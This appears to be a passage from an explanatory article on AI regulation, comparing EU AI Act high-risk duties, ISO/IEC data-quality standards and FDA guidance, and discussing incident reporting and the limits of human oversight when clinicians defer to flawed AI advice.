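The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, to monitor it after release, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw it if it breaks the rules. The organisation using the system must assign people with suitable training and authority to oversee it.

These duties have not started yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

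The table compares the Act's article on data with a set of international standards and two pieces of FDA guidance on medical devices.

| Rule | Status | What an organisation must document | What it must measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Law, but not yet applicable | Where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, and what biases and gaps they looked for | No set figure, though the data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible |
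| ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality | Voluntary standards, with five parts published in 2024 and 2025 | A process for managing data quality | Properties of the data, such as completeness, against targets the organisation chooses |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Published as a draft in January 2025 | How the company collected and managed its data, and how it will monitor the device | The device's performance on independent test data, including for relevant groups of patients |
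| FDA guidance on planned changes to AI devices | Final since December 2024 | Which changes the company intends to make after approval | Whether each new version meets criteria set in advance |

Article 10 of the AI Act and the ISO/IEC standards are mainly about process. A company could follow both carefully and still sell a system that performs badly, because neither sets a maximum error rate. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must state in the instructions, but it doesn't set a minimum either. This is understandable, since no single figure would suit everything the law covers, from exam marking to border control.

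The FDA comes closer to demanding a result, because in its guidance it asks companies how well the device itself performs. FDA guidance isn't binding, even when final, but a company that ignores it needs another way to convince the agency. Performance here still mostly means accuracy on test data, so a device can meet the recommendations without evidence that patients recover more often.

The rules on incident reporting address harm most directly. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, normally within 30 days. Under the AI Act, the usual limit for serious incidents will be 15 days. But these reports describe individual incidents and don't show how often harm occurs, and they are required only after something has gone badly wrong.

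The rules also rely heavily on human oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since the doctors in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course on AI and still did worse when given flawed advice.

US law also relies on oversight. It exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules if, among other conditions, doctors can review the basis for its recommendations themselves. CORA's citations let the dermatology doctors do this, but when they thought a source supported a wrong answer, they gave up their correct one in 15 of 23 cases.
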